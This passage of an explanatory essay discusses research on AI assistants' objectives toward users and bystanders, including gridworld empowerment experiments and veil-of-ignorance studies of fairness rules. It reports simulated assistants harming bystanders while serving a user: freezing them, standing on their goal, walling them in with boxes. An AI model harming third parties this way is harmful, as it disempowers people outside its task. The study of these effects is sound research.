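The difference between the objectives is not significant in the top two rows, but it is large in the bottom two. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment did less damage when it was more capable and could move any box from anywhere, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

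The contrast was sharpest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-pursuing assistant does this because the bystander's movements interfere with the user's progress. An empowerment-maximizing assistant gains less from freezing the bystander because it calculates the user's future on the assumption that the bystander will move at random, so it has already allowed for the movements. This is a hypothesis about why the numbers differ, and the researchers did not test it separately.

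In the layouts where bystanders lost most, one assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed inside it. In a third layout, the bystander began behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared there. Nobody had programmed the assistants to hurt anyone. A rule against causing harm might not cover the corner case, since the assistant only failed to help.

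In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before they could use the goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more points and the user earned fewer.

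A plain sum gives no extra weight to the user. If Ines is the user and Karl the bystander in the ten-hour example, an assistant that maximizes the sum of their bits gives all its time to Karl, and few people would keep an assistant like that. The priority view with ξ at 1 gives Ines more time, but only because she learns slowly, and a fast-learning user would get the smaller share of the hours.

A designer could give the user extra weight. If Ines's term in the priority total counts four times as much as Karl's, the gap formula puts her one bit ahead, at (7, 6). This breaks the condition that it does not matter who holds which level. That is reasonable enough if she is paying for the assistant, but someone has to choose the weight. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which the assistant helps its user freely as long as it does not reduce everyone's aggregate power in the long run.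 This protects bystanders only partly. With ξ at 1, if the user and the bystander each have two bits, the assistant may take half a bit from the bystander provided the user rises to about 2.8.

### What a small grid cannot show

The grids show that an assistant can harm a bystander without being instructed to, and that the choice of objective affects how often this happens. The percentages don't carry over to homes or offices. The program that generates the layouts is designed to start the user in a spot that boxes can close off, and any loss of influence, however slight, counts as disempowerment. A 96 percent rate therefore doesn't measure how much influence the typical bystander lost. Losses are also measured against an assistant that acts at random, so a bystander counted as disempowered might still have been better off than with no assistant at all.

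Capability in the grid means the ability to affect where one will be standing in three steps. It leaves out money, knowledge, legal standing and political voice, and so most of what Sen and Nussbaum had in mind. The simulated bystander also can't complain, ask the user to stop the assistant, or learn to avoid it. Yang and colleagues chose fixed behavior to see whether the problem arises in the simplest case, and they say that people who adapt might make it better or worse.

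The grid also has only one bystander, so it cannot test how an assistant should weigh bystanders against each other, which is where the distributive rules differ most. Summing everyone's empowerment gets harder as the number of people grows, because the assistant has to know what each person can do. The researchers compared user-only objectives with an equal-weight sum, but did not try a threshold, a stronger priority for the worse-off, or any rule that depends on people's past choices.

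### Letting people choose the assistant's rule

Designers could ask the people an assistant will affect which rule it should follow, but their answers are likely to favor themselves, since Karl does best under the sum and Ines does best under equality. Rawls proposed avoiding this with a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) used it to study the choice of a rule for an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*.

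They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analyzed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees in separate fields, ranging from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus for each tree. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. As in the ten-hour example, the assistant achieves more by helping people who are already better placed.

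The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn their own field either before or after choosing. Those who chose before learning it, behind the veil, were more likely to favor the worst-off. The table gives the odds ratio for that choice, comparing people behind the veil with people who knew their field. For example, if people who knew their field split evenly, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil favored the worst-off.

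| Study | What changed | People recruited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, with a written description of the harvest | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested trees in a real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Researchers said that the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 235 | No significant effect |

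The two large studies give the best estimates of the size of the effect. The 95 percent confidence interval in study 1 runs from 2.7 to 37.6, so its estimate is very imprecise.

Study 5 removed the verbal descriptions of the principles but kept the bar charts showing what each would do. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a verbal description to reason morally about principles. Another possible explanation is that the word "disadvantaged" itself steers people toward the more generous option. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

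Economists have often suspected that people behind a veil help the worst-off because they fear being among them. The researchers asked participants about their attitude to risk and had assessors, who did not know which group each participant was in, mark whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5 percent, and political views for even less. But people gave their explanations after choosing, and fairness is a natural reason to give for having helped the disadvantaged, so the comparison probably overstates how much fairness drove the decision. In study 4, the veil still had an effect, although participants knew there was nobody else in the group to be fair to.

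After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would now choose. Some people had reason to switch because their original principle would no longer help them. In study 2, among people who had favored the worst-off and now had a dense field, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The veil made no such difference among people who had chosen the largest harvest, of whom 29 percent and 33 percent, respectively, kept theirs. Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's idea that people keep endorsing principles they choose impartially. However, the second round was hypothetical, so keeping a principle cost nobody any money, and the effect did not appear in studies 4 and 5.

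Studies 2 to 5 in effect replicate study 1, but the same team ran them all. As of early December 2026, no outside group seems to have repeated the experiment with human participants. The closest work is *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which runs Frohlich and Oppenheimer's older experiment on income with AI agents. The agents' judgments could differ from the students' and varied with the underlying model and the language of the discussion, so AI agents are a poor substitute for asking people.

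Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance does not always lead people to favor the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments on moral dilemmas in which it led people to favor the greater good. In their own study, participants chose between only two principles, and the one that helped the disadvantaged was closer to maximin, Rawls's rule, than to a weighted priority. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer also offered a guaranteed floor, most groups preferred it to maximin.

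Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing three more rules: maximizing the total above a floor, equal benefits for everyone, and equal time for everyone. With a floor of four bits, Ines and Karl would get 4 and 12 bits under the first rule, 6.67 each under the second, and 5 and 10 under the third. They also suggest studying what people choose when the assistant belongs to one member of the group. In all five studies it belonged to nobody, so the results do not show how much people think a user's assistant owes to a bystander.
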